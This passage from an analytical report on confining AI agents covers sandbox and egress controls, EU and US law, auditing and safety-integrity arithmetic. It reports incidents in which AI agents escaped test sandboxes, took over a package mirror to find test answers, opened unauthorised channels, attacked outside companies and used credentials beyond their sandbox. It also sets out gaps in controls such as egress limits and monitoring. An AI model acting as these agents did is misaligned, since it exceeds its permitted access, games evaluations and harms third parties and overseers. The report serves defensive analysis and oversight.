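Overall scores were lower, with a median of 18%. Anthropic had the highest, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta fell in between. Anthropic's score predates its rewritten policy.

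These figures rate developers' documents rather than their sandboxes, so a developer would get no credit for excellent isolation it never mentions, and one that makes good promises might not keep them. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But vague wording makes it hard to hold a developer to its framework. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, and often don't make clear who has the final say.

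The definition of containment is also narrow. An agent that steals another company's data without taking its own weights would not have broken containment. Measures against loss of control would be more relevant, but Stelling and colleagues found that these were especially underdeveloped and that most companies described research they hoped to do. After July, OpenAI promised to monitor all training and evaluation runs in which its most capable models use tools, which is much closer to a commitment about the runtime.

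### What a limit on outgoing data stops

RAND's SL4 and the SL5 draft both limit how fast data can leave the place where weights are stored. The calculation behind this measure also shows how protecting weights differs from confining an agent. The time needed to move a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection:

time = size ÷ rate

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte and the hardware limits outgoing data to 1 megabyte a second. A thief would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy them out. The table compares this with smaller files and with a limit a thousand times stricter.

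| What leaves | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 1 kilobyte a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 11.6 days | 32 years |
| File of test answers | 1 megabyte | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Password | 20 bytes | 0.00002 seconds | 0.02 seconds |

The limit works well against theft because weights are so large that a thief has to keep the connection open for days. The limit holds even if nobody notices the attempt, but the defenders still have to act in time. OpenAI's agents kept control of the package mirror for about a week after the first alert, and at 1 megabyte a second a thief could take 60% of this file in that time.

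The same limit hardly affects an agent logging in to somebody else's server, because commands and passwords are tiny and it sends only a few of them. Even the stricter limit would delay a password by only a fiftieth of a second. Tightening it further would stop the model from giving useful answers long before it stopped the agent from sending a password.

RAND's later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, adapts the five levels to the ideas and methods behind a model. A limit on data volume can't do much to protect these secrets, which are also small. The report points out that somebody can pass one on in a brief conversation or by letting another person see a screen.

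RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about these limits even for protecting weights. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and seriously disrupt it. Thiergart and colleagues add that the limit makes sense only if the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output. A model that serves millions of customers may send out a terabyte of answers fairly quickly.

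### Which protections also confine an agent

Measures that protect weights may still help considerably to confine agents. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defences for these two purposes to overlap substantially, and Anthropic's August report lists weight security alongside sandboxing and code review as measures that can block harmful actions by its models. The table shows the overlap for some of RAND's measures. The levels are RAND's, but the last two columns are a judgement based on how each measure works.

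| Measure | First level | Confines an agent? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | SL1 | Yes | The agent's credentials open fewer systems |
| Approval by several people | SL3 | Partly | It protects weights but not systems that need no approval |
| Decoys | SL3 | Partly | They can reveal an agent that is exploring but don't stop it |
| Software allowlists, especially for sandboxes | SL4 | Partly | They block unknown tools, but a coding agent writes its own programs |
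| Limit on output rate | SL4 | Hardly | Small files and commands still get out |
| Confidential computing | SL4 | No | It hides the weights from other software but doesn't restrict what the model does |
| Separate network | SL5 | Yes, if the agent's tools are on it | An escaped agent has no route to the internet |

The separate network is the strongest measure for both purposes, but a developer can isolate the wrong part of the system. The weights normally sit on the machines that run the serving software, while the agent's code runs in a sandbox elsewhere. If the developer isolates only the serving machines, the weights are safer but the agent's outside access is unchanged. RAND's SL5 also makes an exception for weights in production use, because customers need to reach the model.

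Monitoring has a similar gap. RAND's SL2 requires a log of all sensitive interactions with weights, and SL3 adds automatic detection of unusual ones. An agent that uses a stolen password on another company's website does not touch the weight files, so these logs could look normal. The same staff and software might detect the agent's activity, but only if the developer also gives them the harness and network logs.

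Specialists treat the two jobs as separate. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts ranked what AI security most needs. They put permission systems for agents third in importance, just above confidential computing, and tamper-proof hardware for weights eighth. They ranked research on models that attack their host systems separately, and it came fifth for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which could benefit from some of the recommendations, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for this. Irregular also has no obvious reason to favour permissions over weight protection, since it could sell tests of both.

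A developer with a limited budget should probably start with least privilege and with default-deny egress wherever an agent's code runs. These measures help against both thieves and agents, and don't require the new chips and buildings needed for SL5.

### Models kept for internal use

A model that its developer never releases runs only in the developer's own runtime. Many others run there for weeks or months before release. SC Media reported in August that Anthropic had two unreleased successors to Claude Mythos 5, and that staff were using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering work.

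Keeping a model internal prevents criminals from misusing it through a public service and means fewer strangers can send it hidden instructions. The commercial reason to do so is also growing. Thiergart and colleagues expect the value of frontier models to come increasingly from research they do inside the company, more than from sales to customers.

But a model inside a laboratory often has access to things no customer could give it, including the code that trains its successors. In its August report, Anthropic judges that catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant is more likely to come from internal use than from outside use. The July incident, in which OpenAI's internal prototype played the leading role, supports this concern.

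Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to cover frontier models before their release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to slow down, though he rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Regulators could block internal use as well as commercial release. Independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check the safeguards from inside the company, an arrangement Anthropic has already begun.

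The company has also made some voluntary changes. It now requires highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Mathur says the clusters are meant to make it harder for hackers to steal weights and the technology behind them. Whether the clusters also confine the models depends on where the agents' tools run and what those tools can reach.

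Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, staff may not use the model for research that would make its successors more capable. This gives people time to study the model before it helps build the next one. However, if Anthropic considers the model safe for internal use, staff may use it for safety and security research from the start. The rule therefore restricts the model's tasks, not its runtime, and an agent looking for security flaws may need more access than one tuning a training program. The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require for substantially more capable models.

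Security flaws in developers' internal systems are a reason for caution. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Amodei considers that number typical of what AI is now uncovering across the industry. A model with access to those systems could have looked for the same flaws. Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January, partly to improve the protection of its weights. It plans to wait longer if the improvements fall short, which for now it judges itself.

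## What does the law require of a runtime, and who checks?

A developer can be the only judge of its own security unless a law gives that job to someone else. In the European Union (EU), the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act now cover parts of the runtime. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. None of these laws, nor the accord, specifies how strong a sandbox must be.

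### High-risk systems

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which depends on what a system is used for. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that screens job applicants is high-risk while one that summarises meeting notes is not, even if both use the same technology. Other high-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness and managing critical infrastructure.

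Article 15 requires a high-risk system to be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose throughout its life. It must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. The article mentions poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidential information. An agent that leaves its sandbox without outside prompting involves no third party, so this security rule doesn't clearly cover it. The robustness rule deals with errors and faults, so it may not cover an agent that gets round a limit without malfunctioning.

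The EU AI Act doesn't mention tool permissions, but Nannini and colleagues still read Article 15 as requiring limits outside the model, much like NIST's tenets for agent identity. On their reading, if an agent mustn't delete files, its tool should lack the delete function. They reach a similar conclusion about Article 14, which requires effective human oversight, because training may have rewarded a model for evading oversight.

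These rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules will apply on those dates even if the standards are late again. For most uses in the first group, the company that provides the system assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can investigate later.

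### The largest models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2025, a company that provides such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and give the model and its physical infrastructure "adequate" cybersecurity. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach these duties. The Commission can also request information, access to a model or a recall, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

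The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes what "adequate" could mean. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other independent experts led the work on its safety and security chapter. The Code is voluntary, and companies may show compliance in other ways. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

The Code defines insider threats as hostile operations by "humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" with access to sensitive resources. Signatories have to protect themselves against models that copy out their own weights or sabotage the company's work. The Code calls for sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and isolation of the code they run, to guard against copying. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a new insider risk* similarly treats models as insider threats to the US government, where a model that copied itself out might count as an unauthorised disclosure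 or even theft of government property.

This goes further than the NIST documents that Anthropic reviewed, which assume that threats come from outside. But the Code's sandbox is meant to keep the weights in, so, like RAND's levels, it doesn't address an agent that breaks into another company without moving its own weights. The word "hostile" is also a problem, because a company could argue that it doesn't describe what OpenAI's agents did in July, when they were looking for answers to a test.

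A regulator would have a stronger case under the Code's rules on safety. Signatories must assess the risks of losing control of a model and of large-scale cyberattacks, and may continue developing or using the model only if they find the risks acceptable. They also need safeguards that withstand attack. The Code's examples include input filters, staged access and defences against a model that subverts its other safeguards, but not a sandbox or a block on egress.

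The security measures must stop at least an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. This group closely matches the attackers at RAND's SL3. Signatories must also explain how far their measures align with guidance such as RAND's report, which gives RAND's voluntary scale some legal relevance in Europe.

A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than a model that anyone can download. This makes sense for theft, since nobody gains much by stealing weights that are worse than free ones, but not for containment. An agent isn't safe to leave unconfined just because a better model is public, and open models are now good enough to attack real companies.

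### Software products

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", which include connected devices and most software sold for use on a computer or phone. Manufacturers must deliver a product without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, protect it against unauthorised access, limit the ways an attacker could reach it, and supply security updates. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report both flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security.

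The rule on defaults could matter a great deal for agents. A company that sold a desktop agent that ran every tool with its user's full privileges by default would have trouble calling that setup secure. OpenClaw's main session runs this way, but the Act largely exempts open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. This saves manufacturers some work, but the Cyber Resilience Act deals with attacks on the product, and an agent may attack someone else without damaging the product it is part of.

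### The standards that are meant to fill in the details

EU product laws set goals and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the Commission requests from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply. A company may use other methods, but it has to prove that they meet the law's goals.

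This system is behind schedule for AI, as CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, on quality management for companies that provide AI systems. That standard can require a company to have a procedure for choosing security measures, but it won't specify which measures a sandbox needs. The Commission has not yet requested any standard for general-purpose models. It presents the Code of Practice as a comparable tool, though the Code gives no presumption of compliance.

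The draft most relevant to the runtime is prEN 18282, which CEN and CENELEC published for comment in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It supports the security part of Article 15 and groups its measures by type of attack: poisoned data, poisoned models, deceptive inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each type, a company has to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. One clause covers generative AI, and another covers testing, including red-team exercises and pass criteria.

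The draft would help against prompt injection, which it defines to include both direct injection and instructions hidden in documents or web pages. Nannini and colleagues, who worked from the January 2026 drafts, report that it also flags open-ended code execution as a risk. But it defines cybersecurity as resilience against "malicious third parties", and it leaves conventional security of the underlying infrastructure to other standards. That exclusion would apply to both the package mirror and the unpatched kernel in OpenAI's research environment. An escape that nobody instructed also involves no malicious third party, so the draft might cover neither the cause of an incident like July's nor the faults that made it possible.

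DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German listing for the draft, gives 15 July 2026 as the end of the public comment period. In October, the Parliament's briefing still lists the standard as under development. A company can consult the draft now, but it may change, and following it brings no legal benefit.

EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. It is based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code written partly to become the basis of an international standard. Its requirements cover an AI system from design to retirement. Those relevant to a runtime include separating development environments and giving a system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Following EN 304 223 gives a company no presumption of compliance with the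 AI Act, because it isn't a harmonised standard under the Act.

The two texts and an international guidance document, ISO/IEC 27090, cover some of the same ground. Nannini and colleagues found no published table that matches their requirements to one another, so each company has to make its own. They also report a gap in the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act, because the one ETSI is writing for web browsers excludes browsers with built-in AI agents.

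### A coding agent sold in Europe

Suppose a company sells the coding agent from the earlier example to European businesses. Customers install a program that contains the harness, the agent's code runs in a sandbox that the seller hosts, and another company supplies the model. The table lists the main legal text for each part of the runtime.

| Part of the runtime | Main text | What it requires | Applies |
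|---|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Protection of weights, evaluation, incident reports | Since August 2025 |
| Harness on the customer's computer | Cyber Resilience Act | Secure defaults, few points of attack, updates | From December 2027 |
| Hosted sandbox and gateway | Cyber Resilience Act if the product can't work without them; otherwise possibly NIS2, the EU law on securing important services | General protection against attack | From December 2027; NIS2 already, through national laws |
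| Tool permissions and credentials | Cyber Resilience Act in general terms; Article 15 only for high-risk uses | Control of unauthorised access | From December 2027 |
| Contact with people | AI Act, Article 50 | Telling them that they are dealing with AI | Since August 2026 |
| Logs that contain personal data | General Data Protection Regulation | A lawful purpose and limited storage | Since 2018 |
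| Software that the agent writes | Cyber Resilience Act, if the customer sells it | Full product security, for which the customer is responsible | From December 2027 |

The sandbox and the tool permissions do the most to confine the agent, but their rows contain the least specific requirements. Which law covers the sandbox also depends on how the seller packages the product. The Cyber Resilience Act might not apply to an agent offered purely as an online service, with nothing to install.

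Article 15 probably wouldn't apply, since writing software is not in itself a high-risk use. It could apply if a power company let the agent manage part of the grid. Under the Act, a customer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. Nannini and colleagues advise sellers of general-purpose agents either to exclude such uses, by contract and by technical means, or to build for the most strictly regulated use they can foresee. They recommend starting with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, since these determine which laws apply.

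A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system can require a new assessment, and an agent that edits its own harness might make such a change without anybody noticing. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace.

### Models that stay in the laboratory

The AI Act is mainly a law about products. It exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, except tests in real-world conditions. A model used only for internal processes also seems not to count as placed on the market, provided these processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

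Signatories to the Code of Practice accept that they should assess and reduce risks over a model's whole life, including its development before release. The Code also treats the most advanced versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model. A developer therefore can't avoid the Code by removing the safeguards from a model it sells and testing that version.

The Code's wording seems to cover the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. It is much less clear whether it covers OpenAI's internal prototype, which was in the same research environment. A developer in this position would have to secure the shared parts of the environment for the covered model, but could claim that runs using only the prototype were outside the law.

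The exemption for testing made more sense when an unreleased product could hardly hurt anyone outside the company developing it. An agent with internet access can harm outsiders long before it is released. The exemption doesn't cover real-world tests, but that limit doesn't obviously help, since a developer whose sandbox fails never meant to run such a test.

### California, New York and Illinois

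US state laws regulate developers instead of products, so they handle internal models better. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, incorporate national and international standards, and secure the weights of unreleased models. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. Developers send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

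This comes closer to a law on test runtimes than anything in the AI Act. But the developer writes the framework, and SB 53 sets no minimum for its contents, so a framework that promises little is easy to follow. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its framework.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and The Paypers (2026) reports in *New York RAISE Act* that registration for large developers has already opened. Amendments brought the act close to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish a framework, but New York requires developers to report incidents much sooner.

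Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its most important addition is a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California asks developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require an audit.

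### Would a developer have to report an escape from a test?

The reporting rules differ both in their deadlines and in what starts the clock.

| Rule | Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | The same |
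| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | The same |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited flaw in a product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details | National response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State emergency office, or for imminent danger an authority such as the police |
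| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | State regulator |

On 20 July, OpenAI connected its own incident with the one at Hugging Face. Counting from that day, the Code's five-day deadline would have fallen on 25 July and California's fifteen-day deadline on 4 August. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July if the act had been in force. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, before all three deadlines.

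But it might have had nothing to report in California, where SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. Two of them, theft of or tampering with weights and loss of control, count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The July attack caused no deaths or injuries, and no damage on that scale.

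The remaining kind, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law excludes such behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply. The agents also set up an unauthorised communication channel, but a regulator would still have to show that they deceived the company, and that taking over a package mirror to look up test answers made a catastrophe materially more likely. A cautious lawyer might advise reporting, but the developer would have a respectable argument for not doing so.

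The Code's wording fits much better. It lists cyberattacks among serious breaches, and the duty to report starts when the company learns that its model was involved or considers it reasonably likely. Attacks by released models, such as those by Claude Opus 4.7 during Irregular's test, would probably qualify if the breach was serious enough. The initial report must describe the harm, the victims and the chain of events, and a later one must analyse the cause and any safeguards that failed. The Code also calls for signatories to keep their records for at least five years. It is uncertain whether this duty, like the rest of the Code, applies to an unreleased prototype.

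All these deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident, which is a weakness because a company that doesn't look for incidents has no deadline to meet. Anthropic found its January incident in August, after searching its records twice. A report within five days of that discovery would have met the Code's deadline, even though it came seven months after the incident. The Code's reporting measures also don't require the developer to tell the victim, which the October practices do advise. Requiring developers to search test logs at fixed intervals would help victims more than shortening the deadline from five days to three.

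### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen promises over legislation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page that calls for four layers of controls and audits:

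- Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer directly addresses the summer's incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the layer's wording on hacking with the disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The Accord applies during both training and deployment, so it avoids the EU's difficulty with models that never reach the market.

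The Accord creates no legal duties. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, Trump called the standards "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. A company that broke such a public promise might face a claim for deceiving its customers, but nobody has tested that. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

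On 3 December, the administration and the companies agreed on dates. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have its board committee meet by then.

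The order is awkward because the auditor arrives a month before the minimum standards. This could work if the auditor spends January learning how the company's systems fit together. Letting the auditor help write the standards and then assess the company against them would be a mistake, since auditors are poor judges of their own advice. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing, so six auditors could each apply a different test.

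### What an auditor would inspect

The Accord asks auditors whether the controls are "operating as intended". Auditors can already answer that by comparing what a company says with what it does, but the company decides what is intended. If it intended to give its test sandbox an open route to a package mirror, the mirror was operating as intended until the agents took it over. Judging whether the controls are strong enough requires a threshold set outside the company.

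Until there is an agreed set of criteria, an auditor could assemble one from the stricter entries in SP 800-53, the October practices, the Code of Practice and the developer's own promises. The table shows one possible selection.

| What to inspect | How to test it | Available criterion | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of runtimes, including those at outside testers | Compare it with network records and invoices | October practices on risk assessment before a run | A rule on which runtimes need an audit |
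| Egress | Try to connect from inside the sandbox, directly and through each reachable service | SC-7(5), deny by default | A limit on which services may be reachable |
| Isolation | Check versions and patches, then attack the sandbox with people and models | SC-39 and CA-8; the Code's call for sandboxes | The strength or duration of attack to withstand |
| Credentials | Use each one outside its intended task, and again after revoking it | AC-6, least privilege | A maximum lifetime |
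| Logs | Try to alter them from inside, then reconstruct a run from them | AU-9(2), separate storage | A list of events to record |
| Alerts and shutdown | Stage an escape without warning the staff on call | The developer's own limit, such as OpenAI's 30 minutes | A common time limit |
| Decisions to restart | Read the records of who approved them and on what evidence | October practices on recovery | A threshold for refusing |

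A scoring system such as the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy could help with the rows on isolation and egress, but no law refers to one.

An auditor needs far more access for this than for a certificate. The auditor has to run code inside the sandbox, examine the services around it and read the agents' reasoning, ideally using the developer's strongest internal model as the attacker. This access creates a risk, because attackers could get in through the auditor's accounts. The Code of Practice requires outside evaluators to have suitable security protocols of their own. That would have been worth checking at the company that tested models for at least four developers. The Code calls for independent reviews of the developer's own security only where internal expertise is inadequate, and the developer is the first to judge whether it is.

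Clean test results are also weaker evidence than they look. If an agent has a chance p of escaping in any one run, the chance of seeing no escape in n runs is:

(1 − p)^n

An auditor would need about 30,000 runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that the true escape rate is below 1 in 10,000, the limit Irregular gave for its incidents. After 1,000 clean runs, the auditor could show only that the rate is below about 1 in 330. These figures assume that the runs are independent and resemble future runs. A new model breaks the second assumption, so an annual audit like the one in Illinois may show only that the sandbox held last year's model.

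An auditor could instead issue an opinion that applies only to a named model, harness, set of permitted services and kind of task, and that lapses when any of them changes materially. The Code already works somewhat like this for developers' own risk reports, which need an update when a model gains new tools or a near-miss undermines the earlier reasoning. Such an opinion would expire often at a company that changes its harness every week, so the company would need automated tests to cover the smaller changes and an auditor to check those tests.

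OpenAI chose the period that METR and Redwood Research reviewed. Under the Accord, the contract between an auditor and the company it audits should let the auditor choose the dates.

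## Can safety standards for machines be applied to software that looks for ways round its limits?

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants have an agreed figure for how often those systems may fail, but auditors of sandboxes have no such figure for the sandbox barrier. The engineers' figure comes from functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The general standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

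### How IEC 61508 rates a safeguard

Engineers first identify a hazard, a potential source of harm such as a vessel of gas under pressure. They then define a safety function, an action that prevents a harmful event or limits its consequences. IEC (2022) gives the example of a valve that must open within two seconds of the pressure in a vessel reaching 2.6 bar.

Each occasion on which the valve has to act is a demand. The probability of failure on demand, or PFD, is the chance that it doesn't act, and the amount by which the valve reduces the risk is the inverse:

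risk reduction = 1 ÷ PFD

IEC's valve needs a risk reduction of 150, so it may fail about once in 150 demands. In another of IEC's examples, an accident that kills one person would happen about every 10 years without a safety function. A function with a risk reduction of 80 reduces the frequency to about once every 800 years, but doesn't make the accident less deadly.

The standard groups these figures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The table combines IEC's risk reduction bands with the failure measures that Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* gives for each level.

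| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

The last column applies to safety functions that have to act more than once a year or all the time.

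These numbers describe random hardware failures, which happen because parts wear out. An engineer can test a large batch of identical valves, count the failures and expect the next batch to behave similarly. Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as a wrong specification, a software bug or a badly planned change. Every copy of the product has the same fault and fails whenever the triggering conditions occur. Failure rates measured from wear can't predict these failures, so IEC 61508 deals with them mainly by prescribing how people work, from the specification to later modifications, with stricter methods required at higher levels.

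The IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of them and in changes made after commissioning in another 20%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, but the faults in the 2026 tests look similar. In Irregular's tests, for example, the internet connection was open before any model started work.

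A sandbox has almost no parts that wear out, so nearly all its failures are systematic. This is a reason to use the standard's working methods but to be suspicious of its numbers.

### What ISO and IEC are adding for AI

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, covers AI that is part of a safety function, AI that engineers use to design one, and AI that controls equipment guarded by a conventional safety function. A runtime with a network gateway mostly fits the third case, because the gateway contains no AI and restricts a system that does. A monitor built on a language model would be AI inside the safety function, so the operator would also have to show that the monitor is dependable.

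TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements, but its planned successor, TS 22440, will have some. BSI, the British standards body, describes a joint working group that brings together the international committees for AI and for functional safety. DIN's listing for the part on requirements refers to ensuring the safety of "a system using AI technology", whereas TR 5469 refers to AI-controlled equipment. The newer wording could more easily cover an agent that operates no machinery. But organisations are supposed to use TS 22440 together with existing functional safety standards, and one of these, IEC 61508, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, which doesn't obviously include the theft of a database. The specification is also unfinished. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which will give examples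 of application, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that an agent's rate of unsafe actions, and how readily people can interrupt it, could serve as quantitative evidence for this kind of analysis. An engineer could use the unsafe-action rate to estimate how many demands to expect.

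### A worked example

Anthropic has measured something close to such a rate. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

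Suppose, for illustration only, that the models try to leave a properly built sandbox at these rates, and that an operator does 10,000 runs with each. Mythos 5.2 would then make 310 demands on the barriers and Mythos 5 would make 3,900. Suppose also that a barrier fails on 1% of demands, which is at the better end of the SIL 1 range.

expected breaches = runs × demand rate × probability that the barriers fail

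With one barrier, the calculation for Mythos 5.2 gives 10,000 × 0.031 × 0.01, or 3.1 breaches. If the operator adds a second barrier that fails independently of the first, the probability that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001.

Barriers that share a credential or a service can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 10% of each barrier's failures are of this kind, the probability becomes:

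(0.9 × 0.01)² + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000081 + 0.001 ≈ 0.00108

| Barriers | Breaches, Mythos 5.2 (310 demands) | Breaches, Mythos 5 (3,900 demands) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.1 | 39 |
| Two, fully independent | 0.031 | 0.39 |
| Two, with a 10% common-cause share | 0.34 | 4.2 |

The common-cause share increases the expected number of breaches elevenfold. The risk reduction drops from 10,000, the top of the SIL 3 band, to about 925, in SIL 2. Adding more barriers with the same weakness wouldn't help much. A third would lower the probability of a breach only from 0.00108 to 0.00100, so the operator should spend the money on removing the shared weakness instead.

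IEC (2010) provides a method for estimating the effect of common-cause failures in hardware. The 10% used here is a guess, and there is no established way to measure the figure for a container and a network gateway. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, gives a stricter test, under which a layer of protection is independent only if someone can show that it has no potential for common-cause failure with any other layer the operator claims. The two network layers that OpenAI added after July would have to pass that test before anyone multiplied their failure rates.

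The choice of model affects the number of breaches about as much as the second barrier does. Replacing Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.2 cuts breaches by a factor of almost 13 in every row, while adding a second barrier with the shared weakness cuts them by a factor of about 9.

The SIL figures for failures on demand also make these barriers look safer than they are, because those figures assume at most one demand a year and a single test series makes hundreds. The standard would use the hourly column instead. If each run lasts an hour, Mythos 5.2 would breach two independent barriers about 3 times in a million hours, which is roughly SIL 1. When the common-cause share of failures is included, the barriers don't reach SIL 1.

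### Why the failure rate doesn't stay fixed

Unlike pressure in a vessel, an agent can study the system that contains it. The arithmetic above ignores this difference by giving each of the agent's attempts the same small chance of getting through.

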